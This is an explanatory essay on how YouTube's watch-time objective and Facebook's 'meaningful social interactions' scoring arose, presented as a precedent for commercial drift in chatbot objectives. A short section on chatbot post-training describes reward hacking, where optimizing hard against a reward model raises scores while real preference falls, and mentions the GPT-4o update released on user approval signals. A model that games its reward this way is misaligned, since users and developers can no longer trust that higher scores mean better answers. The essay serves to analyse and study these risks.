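# Engagement-optimized recommenders as a precedent for the commercial drift of AI objectives

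## What is an engagement objective, and why might it be a precedent for AI?

A recommender is a system that chooses and orders the posts, videos or other items that each user of a service sees. Recommenders assemble the Facebook feed, YouTube's suggested videos and TikTok's For You page. Most recommenders on social media order items mainly by engagement, which means measured user activity such as clicks, viewing time, comments and return visits. A system has an engagement objective when a company trains, tunes or selects it to raise such a measure.

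Between 2012 and 2018, two of the largest platforms changed their engagement objectives. YouTube moved from clicks to watch time, the time users spend viewing videos. Facebook moved to "meaningful social interactions", a weighted count of likes, comments, reshares and similar actions. The companies' own researchers later recorded harms that they linked to these choices. The episode matters for AI because companies that sell chatbots also need users, and it may be an early case of objective drift, a change over time in what a company optimizes a system for, away from the purpose the company first stated.

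### From candidates to a ranked feed

X, formerly Twitter, has made much of its recommender's code public, so its feed is convenient to examine. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces how the system assembles the For You timeline. When a user opens the timeline, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers whose posts match the user's apparent interests. Filters remove posts that are too old, unsafe or already seen. Machine-learning models then estimate how likely the user is to like each post, reply to it, repost it and so on. The system combines these estimates into a single ranking score for each post, sorts the posts by score and mixes in advertisements.

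The estimates come from past behavior. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reduces the prediction problem to asking how similar users reacted to similar posts. Nobody writes rules about what engages people. The predictions are not very good for any one person, since users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts. They are much better in the aggregate, at finding what will become popular with a large audience or suit a small one.

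The score itself is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of that action)

In *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Eckles (2021) described this as the general pattern across social media feeds. Some weights are negative. For example, in the formula that X (2026) published for its current feed, a post loses points if the user seems likely to report it or to block or mute its author.

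The weights given to predicted actions can determine which post ranks first. In the version of its recommender that Twitter released in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5, according to Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a user has a 12% chance of liking post A and a 0.2% chance of replying to it, while for post B the chances are 2% and 1%. Counting only those two actions, A scores 0.06 + 0.027 = 0.087 and B scores 0.01 + 0.135 = 0.145, so B ranks higher. In August 2026 X published new weights, with the reply down to 5.0. If the weight of a like stays at 0.5, A now scores 0.07 and B 0.06, so A ranks higher even though the user and the predictions are the same.

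The company sets the weights. Li and Gao distinguish forecasting how a user will react from judging what each reaction is worth. Eckles told the senators that managers sometimes choose weights on their judgment alone, but that platforms often use A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compare their behavior. Staff also change the weights frequently. The code Twitter released in 2023 did not include the weights because the company adjusts them too often to keep them there, as Narayanan explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* Twitter had to publish them separately, and without them an outsider could not have learned from the code which reactions the company valued most.

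Real ranking systems are more complicated than the formula. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, describes ranking functions with hundreds of extra terms and adjustments. Most platforms give substantial weight to scores for an item's quality, and several also predict how a user would answer a survey question about the item. Eckles said that established platforms typically do not aim simply to maximize short-run engagement. That is a fair caution against oversimplifying, but it does not explain why platforms give quality the weight they do. The workshop participants generally believed that ranking by many of the quality measures brings users back in the long run, which gives platforms a commercial reason as well as a civic one to use them.

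### Three meanings of "objective"

"Facebook maximizes engagement" could refer to the company's business goal, such as revenue or the number of daily users. It could also refer to the measure used to decide whether to release a tested version to everyone, or to the quantity that the software itself optimizes, item by item, through its training or its ranking score. These can differ, and people often conflate them when arguing about platforms.

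The lower levels exist because the top one can't be used to pick a post. A company may want ad revenue and contented users, but, as Narayanan points out, nobody can measure how showing one item to one person at one moment affects either. Engagement gives feedback on every item shown, so people inside the company translate the goal downward. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) breaks this process into three steps: identify an outcome, turn it into a metric, then use the metric to adjust what the system recommends. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) argues for involving more parties in the choice of metrics, since whoever does the translating has a good deal of power over the result.

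Cunningham and colleagues use four levels because they split the middle one by time period. Launch tests typically run for one or two weeks. Teams also have goals for six to twelve months, which the company checks against a holdout group of users who never received the new features. Short-term and long-term results can conflict. In an example Narayanan cites, Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year, so a team relying on a two-week test would have approved the change.

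Retention, the share of users who come back within a set period such as a day or a week, is closer to the business goal than clicks are, but it takes longer to observe. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) reports that Netflix's A/B tests usually last several months and focus on retention and engagement, on the assumption that the two move together. Netflix runs such long tests because even a 0.5% change in retention can matter to a business like its own. Most companies cannot wait six months to judge each change. A/B tests of any length would also miss some effects, because the method assumes that what happens to one user does not affect another. Narayanan observes that if a feed damages an election, it does so for the control group too, so the comparison may show no difference.

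### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Each step down the levels replaces something hard to measure with a proxy that is easier to measure. Engagement is a proxy for both the money a user will eventually bring the company and the value the user gets from the service. It is a reasonable proxy for both up to a point, since people tend to click on what interests them.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975, holds that a measure stops measuring well once people make it a target. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) presents Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy of four ways this happens, each of which can be illustrated with a feed. First, a proxy never matches its goal exactly, so selecting the items that score highest also selects those whose scores most overstate their value. Second, a relationship that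 holds in the normal range can break at the extremes. An hour of viewing may be a sign of enjoyment, but nine hours may be a sign of something else. Third, the link between proxy and goal may not be causal. Contented users might comment a lot, for example, but provoking comments wouldn't make users content. Fourth, other people can game the proxy. When YouTube ranked videos by clicks, misleading and sexualized thumbnails were widespread.

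Some proxies are more harmful to optimize than others. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure further stops helping the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the form that applies depends on the distribution of the mismatch between measure and goal, especially its tail. Roughly, if enormous mismatches are rare but not vanishingly rare, the items that score highest under hard optimization will be the ones on which the measure is most wrong. Goodhart's law is therefore a reason to look for harm from an engagement objective, but it does not establish that the harm occurred.

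### How a chatbot gets its objective

A chatbot begins as a base model trained to continue text, and post-training then shapes how it behaves toward users. In May 2025, OpenAI said it fine-tunes the base model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models, then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives numerical rewards for them, and shifts toward the kind that get higher rewards. People cannot grade every answer by hand, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to do it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that human raters pick the better of two answers, the reward model learns to predict their picks, and developers use its scores to train the chatbot. This training usually also penalizes the chatbot for moving too far from a fixed reference version of itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*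 (Lambert, 2025) covers the many variants now in use.

The reward model is a proxy for what people prefer, so Goodhart's law applies to it. If developers optimize too hard against it, the score may keep rising while real preference levels off or falls. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this pattern with work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), it occurs because strong optimization leads the chatbot to produce kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial marks of quality dominate the score. All this can happen without a commercial motive. But the procedure also allows the reward to come from either paid raters or user signals, which are traces of user behavior such as a thumbs-up or a continued conversation.

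### The argument from precedent

Some argue that the analogy between recommender feeds and chatbots is fundamentally flawed, because companies and AI systems get their goals in different ways. Companies that make money grow and the others shrink, so market selection can lead a firm to pursue something that none of its founders chose. An AI system gets its goals from training, which its designers control. They pick the data and the reward, test the result, and can train the system again if they dislike it. On this view, the faults of companies need not carry over to the systems they build.

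The reply is that developers choose training objectives under market pressure. In *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, Edelson (2025) similarly argues that business models drive the decisions of the people who design feeds. Market pressure would reach the system through its designers' control, and nobody would have to intend harm or even notice a change of purpose. The reply has four premises, all of them necessary.

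1. **Revenue depends on use.** On platforms that live on advertising, more time means more ads shown and more behavioral data to sell against, as Costello, Kavanaugh and colleagues set out in a 2026 primer for judges. An endowment of the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, paid for that primer, but KGI's *Better Feeds* (2025), from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, describes the same incentive. The premise is less obvious for a product that people pay for by subscription, and *Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that the choice of performance measure can depend heavily on the business model. The evidence that bears on it is the part money played in YouTube's and Facebook's decisions, and how AI companies earn theirs.

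2. **Use is easy to measure.** YouTube researchers wrote in 2016 that they trained on completed views in preference to thumbs or surveys because they had orders of magnitude more of them, in a passage Narayanan quotes. For chatbots the matter turns on which user signals developers collect, and whether those signals can enter a reward model or a test.

3. **What a company measures decides what it launches.** KGI reports that platforms reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. The internal records of Facebook and YouTube show how often such gains won out over other concerns, and when they lost. Among chatbots the best-known case is the GPT-4o update of 2025, which OpenAI released on positive signals from users although expert testers had found it "slightly off", as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* recounts.

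4. **Launches shape the system.** A new set of weights changes what a recommender shows, and users' reactions to the new feed become the data for the next round of predictions. Whether a chatbot's character bends in a comparable way is something researchers can test, by training language models on approval, return visits or sales and looking at what else changes.

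## How did YouTube come to maximize watch time?

When YouTube began recommending videos in 2008, it ranked them by popularity, without personalization, and put the most popular ones on one big "Trending" page. Few people watched them, and most viewing came from searches and links on other sites. Cristos Goodrow, an engineer who had worked on the recommender for over a decade, gave this account in YouTube's *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021).

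Goodrow became responsible for search and recommendations in early 2011, when the team valued views most. The engineers applied machine learning to the recommender and set it to maximize clicks, and views surged. When they looked at what users were doing, they found that people often hopped from video to video instead of finishing long ones, Goodrow told Business Insider for *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). A user searching for footage of a recent fight might click on a thumbnail of a punch with a title about a knockout, find a man in his living room talking about the punch, and try another video. Each click counted as a success, so someone who needed five clicks to find the fight added five times as much to the total as someone who needed one.

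### From clicks to minutes

On March 15, 2012, YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in what it recommended. Daily views immediately fell by about 20%. Goodrow alternated between pride and panic until he saw from the data that as many people were visiting as before and that watch time was rising. Creators phoned to say that something on YouTube was broken. One, who had quit his job to make what Goodrow described as misleading videos, no longer knew how he would pay his mortgage. Some executives also objected, according to Jack Nicas of the Wall Street Journal, quoted in ClickZ's *YouTube is "on pace to eclipse TV" thanks to savvy algorithm use*. Nicas attributed the fall in clicks partly to users staying longer with each video, as the change intended.

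YouTube gave its reasons that August in *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012). It had designed the old system "to drive views", which had rewarded videos that attracted clicks. The company reasoned that more watching was a sign that viewers were happier with what they found, and that it also meant more engaged audiences and more revenue for YouTube's partner creators. The post also gave growth as a motive. People were watching over 4 billion hours of YouTube a month, but the average household watched several hours of television a day, so YouTube still had "a lot of growing to do". The post left out YouTube's own advertising income, but Business Insider's article said that longer visits would mean more ads and more money for YouTube.

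YouTube wrote that, under the new measure, it favored suggestions that would increase viewing of the next video and the ones after it. Some creators had been shortening their videos so that a larger share of viewers would finish them. YouTube told them this was unnecessary because it was optimizing for "a longer viewing session".

Watch time fixed the fault Goodrow's team had found. A tricked viewer usually leaves within seconds, so a deceptive video gets little watch time. But YouTube was inferring that viewers were happier because they stayed longer, and that inference could not be tested with data on how long people stay.

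### The billion-hour goal

Months after the switch, YouTube's executives announced a goal of one billion hours of watch time a day by the end of 2016. Optimistic forecasts at the time were for 400 million hours a day by then, according to Nicas. YouTube reported 4 billion hours a month in 2012, or about 130 million a day, so the goal was more than seven times that level.

According to *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant* (2019), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Daily Herald, Salar Kamangar set the goal while he ran YouTube. YouTube was a third of the way there when Susan Wojcicki succeeded him in 2014. She later told the investor John Doerr that some people had thought the goal would "break the internet", but that such a clear and measurable objective seemed likely to energize the staff. YouTube reached it in October 2016. Goodrow announced the milestone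 a few months later in *You know what's cool?* (2017), where he repeated the 2012 reasoning that time was a better guide than views to whether someone really enjoyed a video.

For those years the company's business goal and the quantity its software predicted were nearly the same. The engineers who built the ranking model got their target from Product, a separate division of YouTube. At a conference in March 2017, someone asked Paul Covington, one of those engineers, how they decided what to aim for. "Product tells us that we want to increase this metric," Covington replied, and the engineers then increased it.

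### How the model learned watch time

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes YouTube's recommender as two neural networks. The first picks candidate videos from the whole site, and the second ranks them. The ranking network is trained to predict watch time.

The ranking network learns from impressions, the occasions on which YouTube showed a user a video, whether or not the user clicked it. Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, ordinarily learns the odds of a click, which are the number of clicked impressions divided by the number of unclicked ones. Covington and colleagues kept the method but weighted each clicked impression by the time the user spent watching, while giving each unclicked impression a weight of one.

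Suppose that N impressions look alike to the model, that users clicked k of them, and that Tᵢ is the time watched after click i. Training looks for the probability p that minimizes the weighted loss:

loss = −ΣTᵢ log p − (N − k) log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the learned odds:

p / (1 − p) = ΣTᵢ / (N − k)

The expected watch time per impression is ΣTᵢ / N. Only the denominators differ, and since users ignore most of what a site shows them, N − k is close to N. The odds are therefore close to the expected watch time, and the system can rank by them directly. Here are two invented videos, each with 1,000 impressions:

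| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 20 | 50 |
| Minutes watched per click | 5 | 1 |
| Odds if every click counts as one | 20/980 ≈ 0.020 | 50/950 ≈ 0.053 |
| Odds if clicks count by minutes watched | 100/980 ≈ 0.102 | 50/950 ≈ 0.053 |
| Actual minutes per impression | 0.100 | 0.050 |

A system that ranks by clicks puts B first. Weighting by minutes puts A first, although fewer than half as many people clicked it. The odds overstate A's watch time by about 2% and B's by about 5%, which is too little to change the order. The approximation would be inaccurate if users clicked most of what they saw. At a click rate of one half, the odds would be double the true watch time.

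Besides rewarding honesty, the formula can favor long videos, because it counts minutes watched and ignores how much of the video they cover. If 10 people in 1,000 watch twelve minutes of an hour-long monologue and give up, the monologue gets 120 minutes. If 30 in 1,000 watch a three-minute song to the end, the song gets 90 and ranks lower. In 2012 YouTube told creators that longer videos would not necessarily do better, because it is harder to hold viewers through them. That is true, but creators who could hold viewers still had an incentive to make longer videos. YouTube's help page for creators now lists the average percentage viewed alongside the average duration among its ranking signals, which helps short videos like the song.

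### Asking viewers what they thought

Goodrow conceded in 2021 that "not all watchtime is equal", and gave the example of staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube's remedy was to measure "valued watchtime". The company asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts the time as valued only if they give four or five. Most viewers never answer a survey, so YouTube trained a model on the answers it does get to predict everyone else's, and it checks the predictions against real answers held back from training.

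It is hard to say when viewer satisfaction began to matter to YouTube's recommender. In *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019), a spokeswoman said the recommender changed in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which YouTube judged by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. According to the Bloomberg investigation, YouTube said that since 2017 it had recommended videos based on a metric called "responsibility", which also drew on surveys. A company post from January 2019 said YouTube had addressed clickbait by moving from views to viewer satisfaction, but did not mention that it had spent years in between maximizing watch time.

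By 2019 YouTube's ranking network was predicting both engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction, such as likes, ratings and dismissals (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019, *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*). A formula multiplied these predictions together, using weights that engineers tuned by hand, so a very poor prediction for satisfaction could lower the score of a video that did well on everything else.

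A network that shares all its lower layers among several prediction tasks can do worse at each when the tasks have little in common. Zhao and colleagues gave the network eight small sub-networks called experts, and the network learned a separate mixture of them for each objective. In live tests on YouTube, this raised time spent watching recommended videos by 0.45% and a satisfaction measure based on survey ratings by 3.07%, compared with a smaller network without experts. Part of the gain came from size alone, since a network of the same complexity without experts gained 0.1% and 1.89%. Both measures rose, so YouTube did not have to choose between them in this test. When they conflicted, the hand-tuned weights determined how much each counted.

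The same team also tackled a problem unrelated to the choice of which behavior to count. Users tend to click whatever is at the top of a list, so a model that learns from those clicks comes to favor the videos its predecessor put there, and the error reinforces itself. Zhao and colleagues added a small side network that learns how much of a click to credit to a video's position, and left position out when ranking for live users. Engagement rose by 0.24%. They warned that user logs contain other biases, some of them unknown.

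Surveys can identify videos that people regret watching, but they are much less useful against videos that viewers love and others consider harmful. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher whom Bergen and Shaw interviewed, pointed to Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy. Its five latest videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Fans answer surveys the same way, so a score based on viewers' feedback works against extreme material only if its audience dislikes it. Coordinated groups can also lower a score, as YouTube found in 2018 when masses of viewers disliked its own year-end video to protest company policy.

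### Demoting "borderline" videos

Goodrow made much the same point about viewers who report being very satisfied by a video that says the Earth is flat. For such cases, YouTube turned to judgments from outside the audience. In January 2019, the company announced in *Continuing our work to improve recommendations on YouTube* that it would recommend fewer videos that come close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples included phony miracle cures and false claims about the September 11 attacks. YouTube had rejected a similar rule that a Google engineer proposed in 2016.

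*The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, YouTube's report of December 2019, explains how the company demotes borderline videos. Outside evaluators judge a sample of videos against public guidelines, with up to nine opinions on each, and doctors assess claims about medical treatments. YouTube trains machine-learning models on the consensus and applies them to hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day. The recommender then demotes the videos that the models classify as borderline, regardless of how much viewers like them.

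By June 2019, US views of borderline content from recommendations had fallen by more than half, according to YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate*. By the autumn, after more than 30 changes, US watch time on this content from recommendations of channels the viewer did not subscribe to was down 70% since January. These are large effects, though YouTube measured them itself and used its own definition of borderline. YouTube extended the effort to every market in March 2021, according to a company fact sheet.

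The rule was deliberately narrow, applying to less than 1% of the videos on YouTube. Those videos remained available in search and could still be recommended to a channel's subscribers. YouTube continued to rank all other videos by predicted engagement and satisfaction.

In 2015 YouTube began demoting sensational tabloid videos on its homepage. Goodrow reported that this increased total watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with setting no limits. If that is right, the ranker had been failing to maximize even watch time, because it chose videos that increased viewing when they were recommended but reduced it over the following weeks.

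### The search for "quality watch time"

Three months after the borderline announcement, Bergen and Shaw reported that YouTube had introduced two new internal measures in the previous two years. One was the total time people spent on YouTube, including time spent reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was supposed to identify videos that did something more constructive than keep people on their phones. People familiar with the plans said the company had not yet decided how to calculate it.

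YouTube used such measures as targets for most business and technical decisions, including staff pay, and the new ones also affected search results, advertising and payments to creators. A broader count of time would have left the 2012 incentive in place, while a demanding definition of quality could have slowed the growth of ad revenue. Quality was also technically difficult to judge, because software at the time could find every video about the moon landing but was poor at identifying the ones that denied it had happened. YouTube declined to comment on the new measures or say whether it had abandoned watch time.

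### What YouTube optimizes now

Google's engineers later let an automated search tune the ranking formula, and have since replaced the formula with one that a model learns. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that YouTube launched on the page where people watch videos, then on its home page and in Shorts, its feed of short clips. The main reward is "user satisfaction on watches", added up over a user's future activity, with later rewards counting for less. The system tries to maximize this total without letting other objectives fall below set levels.

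The system scores a video partly by its "lift", the future reward if the user clicks on it minus the future reward if the user clicks on nothing. The subtraction matters because someone who ignores the suggestions beside a video may return through the home page an hour later. When Wu and colleagues removed the subtraction, the watch page's own contribution rose by 0.2%, but the top-line result fell by 0.46%. Without the subtraction, the system credited the page with satisfaction that users would have found elsewhere on YouTube.

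This corrects much of the short-sightedness of ranking one click at a time. But "long-term" is an overstatement, because the system trains on the past few days of user activity and the live tests lasted about a week. Time well spent away from YouTube also adds nothing to the total.

Language models now help to choose the candidates. In *PLUM*, He, Heldt and colleagues (2025) turned each video into a short code that a language model can read and write like words, then trained the model to produce the code of the next video a user would click. A "handcrafted reward signal" determines how much each click counts in training. This resembles the 2016 design, which weighted each click by the time watched. Watch time and the share of each video watched are now part of the viewing histories the model learns from.

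YouTube's latest public account is an interview with Todd Beaupré, its senior director of growth and discovery, which the company released on September 1, 2026. PPC Land reports in *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* that Beaupré described the aim as long-term user value, which YouTube judges by whether people return and feel that the service gave them value. "No metric on its own is a good indicator of value," Beaupré said. Watch time can mislead when a viewer sits through a video waiting for a payoff that never comes. The weight given to each metric varies between people and from moment to moment, and time spent may count for more on a television than on a phone, where tapping "like" is easier.

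Beaupré gave no figures that outsiders could use to check this, and the interviewer was a YouTube employee. His account fits the technical papers, which show that YouTube moved away from the single measure it used in 2012. But YouTube still uses watch time in other decisions. When creators test alternative titles for a video, YouTube picks the winner by watch time per impression, which its ranking model learned to predict in 2016. When Beaupré defended a redesign of the desktop home page, he said that YouTube would not have released it if it had reduced viewing.

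## How did Facebook come to maximize "meaningful social interactions"?

Facebook changed its objective because the activity it valued was falling, whereas YouTube had given up on clicks nearly six years earlier while they were still rising. Through 2017, people commented on, liked and reshared Facebook posts less than before. They also published fewer "original broadcast" posts, the company's term for what people write or photograph themselves. Original posting had been declining for years, and nothing Facebook tried had stopped it. People inside the company feared that users might eventually leave altogether.

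The evidence comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed in 2021. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz's Wall Street Journal article based on those documents, quotes a data scientist who wrote in 2020 that the teams studying the problem "never really figured out why metrics declined". The teams' best guess was that video and other professional material had taken over too much of the News Feed, the scrolling page of posts where people spend most of their time on Facebook.

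### The announcement of January 2018

On January 11, 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he was changing his product teams' goal from "helping you find relevant content" to "helping you have more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). The feed would show more posts from friends, family and groups, and fewer from businesses, brands and media. Zuckerberg acknowledged that some news starts conversations, but wrote that watching video or reading news was too often "just a passive experience" (Nieman Lab, 2018). He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed at the time, described the aim as less "consuming media in isolation" in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing* (2018).

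Facebook's public and internal reasons for the change both began with the concern that users were watching too much passively. In an internal training video, an employee said that Facebook had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and also had business reasons to act: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." Zuckerberg also made a commercial case publicly, telling investors on the *META Q4 2017 Earnings Call* that people will put up with ads to see something they care about, but are more likely to skip past an ad on a viral video they just happened upon. Facebook gave much less publicity to the fall in commenting and sharing, which made the change look more like a sacrifice than it was.

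### Did people spend less time on Facebook?

Zuckerberg warned in his announcement that he expected time on Facebook, and some measures of engagement, to go down. Less than three weeks later, Facebook (2018) said it had made changes that cut the time people spent there by roughly 50 million hours a day. That figure describes the last quarter of 2017, when Facebook began showing fewer viral videos, so it does not measure the effect of the new objective. Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage* also placed the fall before the January announcement.

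On the earnings call, Zuckerberg put the reduction in time spent at about 5%. That implies a total of around a billion hours a day, the level YouTube had reached in October 2016. The loss averaged about two minutes a day for each of Facebook's 1.4 billion daily users. Daily users in the United States and Canada also fell by 700,000, the first quarterly fall there in the company's history, and Facebook said the changes had contributed to it.

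Accounts conflict about whether people spent less time on Facebook after the launch. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined, as Facebook had predicted, while tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. In *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*, his 2021 reply to Haugen, Zuckerberg said the company had made the change knowing that people would spend less time on Facebook. But Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN article based on the same leaked documents, reports that according to an internal note from November 2019, the change increased the time users spent looking at their News Feeds during 2018. Both could be true if people scrolled through more of the feed and watched less video elsewhere on Facebook, but neither account gives figures that would settle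 it. The 50 million hours are therefore good evidence that Facebook would accept some loss of time, but they don't show what effect the new objective had.

Publishers' losses were clearer. In the first half of 2018, BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% from the previous six months, ABC News's fell 12% and Breitbart's fell 46%, according to Comscore data that Hagey and Horwitz cite.

### Choosing the weights in a month

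The News Feed team adopted meaningful interactions as its goal in November 2017 and needed a working measure by the end of the year. In a note dated December 21, staff asked how, in little more than a month, they could use "rigorous research and science" to decide how much a like should count relative to a comment.

Facebook relied partly on a survey that asked over 69,000 people, in five of the countries where it had the most users, what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who was interacting with them than about the kind of interaction. Many put a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the person who shared it and that person's friends. According to the note, the survey "helped validate" and "fine tune" what the company's data scientists had found by other means, so the weights did not come from the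 survey alone.

Facebook also ran experiments that gave some posts slightly more likes and others slightly more comments. Staff used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write in response to the likes, comments and reactions they received. A comment could therefore be given a high weight partly because it led its recipient to post again. This was a sensible measure for a company worried about a shortage of posts, but it didn't show whether the exchange meant anything to either person.

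Jenna Burrell, of the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the research looked limited, since the note did not mention asking people about the content of the posts or comments. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies media at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, thought such a change needed "thousands of different ways of testing it". He also pointed out that people in some countries, such as Myanmar, used Facebook more for news than for keeping up with friends. A Facebook spokeswoman said the company had run three tests before the launch, using different strengths of the scale, and had based the change on a significant amount of research. She denied that MSI was a "sea change", because the ranking had already counted likes, comments and shares. The ranking had indeed counted these before, but MSI gave them new weights.

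### How MSI scored a post

Facebook began by giving each kind of interaction a number of points. Hagey and Horwitz list these:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Metz gives 15 points for an RSVP to an event and otherwise agrees. A comment was "significant" if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Messages and reshares could also qualify by including a photo or video. The high value of a reshare with text seems inconsistent with the survey, in which many people did not care much about reshares. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan presumes that Facebook wanted to find posts that might go viral and boost them further.

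The company then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the people interacting were. The multiplier was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

These two steps are enough to count interactions that have already happened, which is how Facebook measured its success. To order a feed, it had to predict them. Narayanan pieced together the ranking formula from the leaked documents and Facebook's public descriptions:

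MSI score = affinity × Σ (predicted probability of interaction × points for that interaction)

Affinity is how close the user is to whoever posted the item. Facebook had used a similar factor in EdgeRank, its formula from around 2010. Engineers also set EdgeRank's weights for broad types of content, such as photos, by hand. By 2018 a machine-learning model could learn without such weights that a particular user preferred photos, or posts from friends. Narayanan therefore reads the affinity factor as a deliberate attempt to favor friends and family, even where this meant somewhat less engagement in the short term.

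Here are two invented posts. Post A is a picture of a newborn baby. Post B is a complaint about a plan to close a street to cars, and most of the comments on it are angry. Suppose Facebook predicts these responses for every 10,000 people who see each post:

| | Points each | A: number | A: points | B: number | B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 200 | 200 | 30 | 30 |
| Reactions ("love" for A, "angry" for B) | 5 | 10 | 50 | 20 | 100 |
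| Significant comments | 30 | 4 | 120 | 25 | 750 |
| Total | | 214 | 370 | 75 | 880 |

B ranks higher than A because it earns more than twice as many points, even though it gets about a third as many responses. A comment's tone doesn't affect how many points it earns. "You people are a disgrace" has five different words and earns 30 points, while "Congratulations!" is too short to count as significant.

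The totals assume that everyone involved is a friend of the author, and that friends have a multiplier of one. If B's critics are all strangers to its author, B's score falls to 264 and A ranks first. If they all belong to the same group as the author, B scores 440 and still ranks first. The multiplier was therefore a safeguard, but reshares offered a way around it. When someone reshares a stranger's post, the people arguing underneath are often the resharer's friends, and their comments would presumably count at the higher rate.

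### Downstream MSI

The formula above concerns what one user will do with one post. Facebook also had a model, "downstream MSI", that made a post more likely to appear in a user's feed if people were likely to comment on it or share it as it moved down a chain of reshares.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a user will reshare a post, and that their reshares tend to lead to three significant comments further down the chain. At 30 points each, and ignoring closeness, the expected value of those comments is 0.01 × 3 × 30 = 0.9 points. That is almost as much as the post would earn if the user were certain to like it. The numbers are invented and the calculation is rough, but it shows how a post could reach someone who had little interest in it because of the reactions it might provoke among others.

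By 2019 Facebook's data scientists were linking the spread of false and inflammatory posts to long chains of reshares, and in the spring of 2020 the company removed downstream MSI from the ranking of civic and health content. Staff proposed removing it more broadly. The manager who briefed Zuckerberg wrote that he was willing to test this but not to launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". By then Facebook was using MSI as a goal for staff, a way to rank the feed and a test that other changes had to pass.

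Removing the model from only some topics also required software that could recognize those topics. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal note, says that the software for spotting civic content missed a lot of it in many of the countries that Facebook considered at risk of violence. The team planned a month-long test there on 4% of users, a quarter of whom would be a control group. One version would stop applying the downstream model for shares to any content. The others would slow posts moving quickly down a chain of reshares, or demote posts at least two reshares away from the original. The team intended such measures for crises and preferred them partly because they did not require judging individual posts, which made them easier to defend.

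### Revising the points

Facebook changed the points several times. Merrill and Oremus (2021) traced the values of the reaction emojis in a Washington Post article, *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. From 2017, each of the five new reactions was worth five likes, although Facebook told the news site Mashable that year that reactions counted only "a little more than likes". In 2018, Facebook cut the value of each to four likes.

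Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticized the Post's headline for singling out anger, since "love" had the same weight. The objection is fair, because users clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times, so the formula rewarded about 26 "love" reactions for every "angry" one. But the two reactions could still have different effects at the same weight, since Facebook's researchers found in 2019 that "angry" reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts.

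Staff proposed that year to give the reactions different weights. The company dropped the plan at the last minute because, as one employee put it, "the voice of caution won out" against distinguishing between emotions. Early in 2020 it cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5. In July, after further research found that people disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, staff had to choose between 0.5 and zero for "angry". They asked the communications department which would be "more externally defendable" and chose zero. Facebook made the change that September and raised "love" to two.

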